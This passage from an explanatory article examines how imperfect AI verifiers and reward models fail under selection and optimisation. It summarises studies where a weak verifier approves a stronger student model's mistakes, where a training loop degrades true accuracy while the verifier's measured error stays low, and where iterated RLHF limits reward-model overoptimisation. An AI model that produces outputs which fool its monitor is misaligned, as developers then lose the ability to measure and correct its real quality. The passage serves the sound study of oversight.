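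The researchers used arithmetic word problems from the GSM8K dataset and hard problems from the MATH dataset. The verifier saw the problem and the student's working, but not the correct answer, which the researchers kept for measuring errors. The verifiers were general-purpose OpenAI models that followed a prompt, and none had learned from a reviewer's labels. The results therefore concern selection against an imperfect judge in general and do not test whether a monitor becomes more accurate than its labels.

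On the arithmetic problems, GPT-4o mini was always the verifier, and the students ranged from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The verifier accepted 12% of the smallest student's wrong answers (95% interval 8% to 17%) and 55% of the 14-billion-parameter student's (44% to 66%). The rates for the three largest students, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, did not differ clearly.

Rajput and colleagues suggest that stronger students make subtler mistakes. Another possible reason is that the problems a strong student gets wrong are harder for the verifier too. Even with the increase, fewer wrong answers may reach users, because stronger students make fewer mistakes. If a weak student is wrong on 60% of problems and the verifier accepts 12% of those answers, 7.2% of all answers are accepted mistakes. If a strong student is wrong on 10% and the verifier accepts 55% of those answers, the figure is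 5.5%.

A stronger verifier accepted fewer mistakes but cost more to use. On the hard problems, with a 7-billion-parameter student, GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers and GPT-4.1 accepted about 5%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong. At these rates, out of 1,000 answers, it would reject about 370 of the 390 wrong ones and about 90 of the 610 correct ones. The teacher would then answer nearly half of the questions, which removes much of the saving.

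### Training on the verifier's rejections

Rajput and colleagues also tried to improve the student. In each round, the student answered a batch of arithmetic problems, the verifier judged the answers, and the teacher rewrote the rejected ones. The researchers then retrained the student from its original state on all the answers rewritten so far. They hoped the student would need fewer corrections each round.

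With a 7-billion-parameter student and GPT-4o mini as the verifier, the error rate of the delivered answers as judged by the verifier was about 3% in every round, but their true error rate ranged from 14% to 32%. The true error rate stayed near 13% with a student that received no training.

The student had become worse, and a developer who measured quality only through the verifier would not have noticed. The same decline occurred with a smaller student and with every teacher tested, and some students eventually got every answer wrong. Rajput and colleagues blame the training examples, which were unusually hard, were written in another model's style, and eventually broke the format of the students' answers. The experiment therefore does not show a student learning to exploit its verifier. Each training run used a single random seed, so the exact path from 14% to 32% could easily differ in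 another run, although the gap between 3% and the true rate is large.

The researchers propose a limit on how much such a loop could improve the student, if it did so at all. Let q be the share of the student's initial answers that are wrong, and β the share of those wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The loop corrects only rejected answers, so it never corrects the accepted mistakes, which make up a share qβ of all answers. If q is 30% and β is 40%, the error rate would settle at 12%.

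This floor is a conjecture, because none of their loops with real language models improved the student. Learning from corrected mistakes may also fix some of the accepted ones. If each percentage point of corrected mistakes removes γ points of accepted ones, the final error rate is

qβ − γq(1 − β).

In a computer simulation of a simpler classification task, qβ was 33.4%, but the error rate settled at 24.9%, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.83. The error rate measured by the verifier was 4.6%. The researchers had programmed the verifier to approve everything in one region of the inputs, and they acknowledge that this largely guaranteed errors would persist there.

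### Retraining the monitor on its failures

Rajput and colleagues kept the verifier fixed throughout. A developer could instead retrain a monitor whenever optimisation produces outputs that fool it. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning gives an optimistic estimate of the benefit. Suppose that the developer divides a total distance d into k equal rounds, trains a new reward model before each, and gets the same α and β every time. The k rounds then produce a total gain of

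k·(d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k.

The last term is the benefit of retraining. It grows with the logarithm of k, so going from two rounds to four adds only as much as going from one to two.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested retraining the reward model over four rounds. In each round, the latest language model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the better answer in each pair. The researchers then trained a new reward model, with 70 or 160 million parameters, on those labels.

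After one round, heavy optimisation pushed the gold score below zero, but after four rounds the gold score stayed positive even at high divergence, and the reward model's scores were much closer to the gold scores. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Some overoptimisation remained under every method tested.

The best results came from training each reward model on the labels from all rounds so far and restarting the language model from its original state each round. Using only the newest labels worked less well, as did averaging the successive reward models. A language model carried over from the previous round for further training often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation. In practice, a developer would need to keep the old labels and discard a model that had learned to exploit the monitor.

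Retraining also requires labels that are correct on the new outputs. The labels from Wolf and colleagues' gold model were correct by definition, but a real reviewer may misjudge the same outputs as the monitor. If optimisation leads a model to write bad messages that the message reviewer mistakenly approves, retraining on her verdicts will reinforce the error. In Rajput and colleagues' simulation, the final error rate fell from 25% to 14% when four verifiers with independent blind spots checked each answer and any one of them could reject it. A monitor's blind spots are unlikely to be independent of those of the reviewer it learned from.

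Selection makes failures easier to find if someone can recognise them. In the example at the start of this section, an expert will find about one bad answer by checking 100 randomly chosen candidates, but about 63 by checking 100 winners of best-of-100 selection. Suppose that retraining on those failures reduces the share of candidates that are bad but get top scores from 1% to 0.1%. Best-of-100 selection then picks a bad answer about 10% of the time, but increasing the number of candidates to 1,000 brings the rate back to about 63%.
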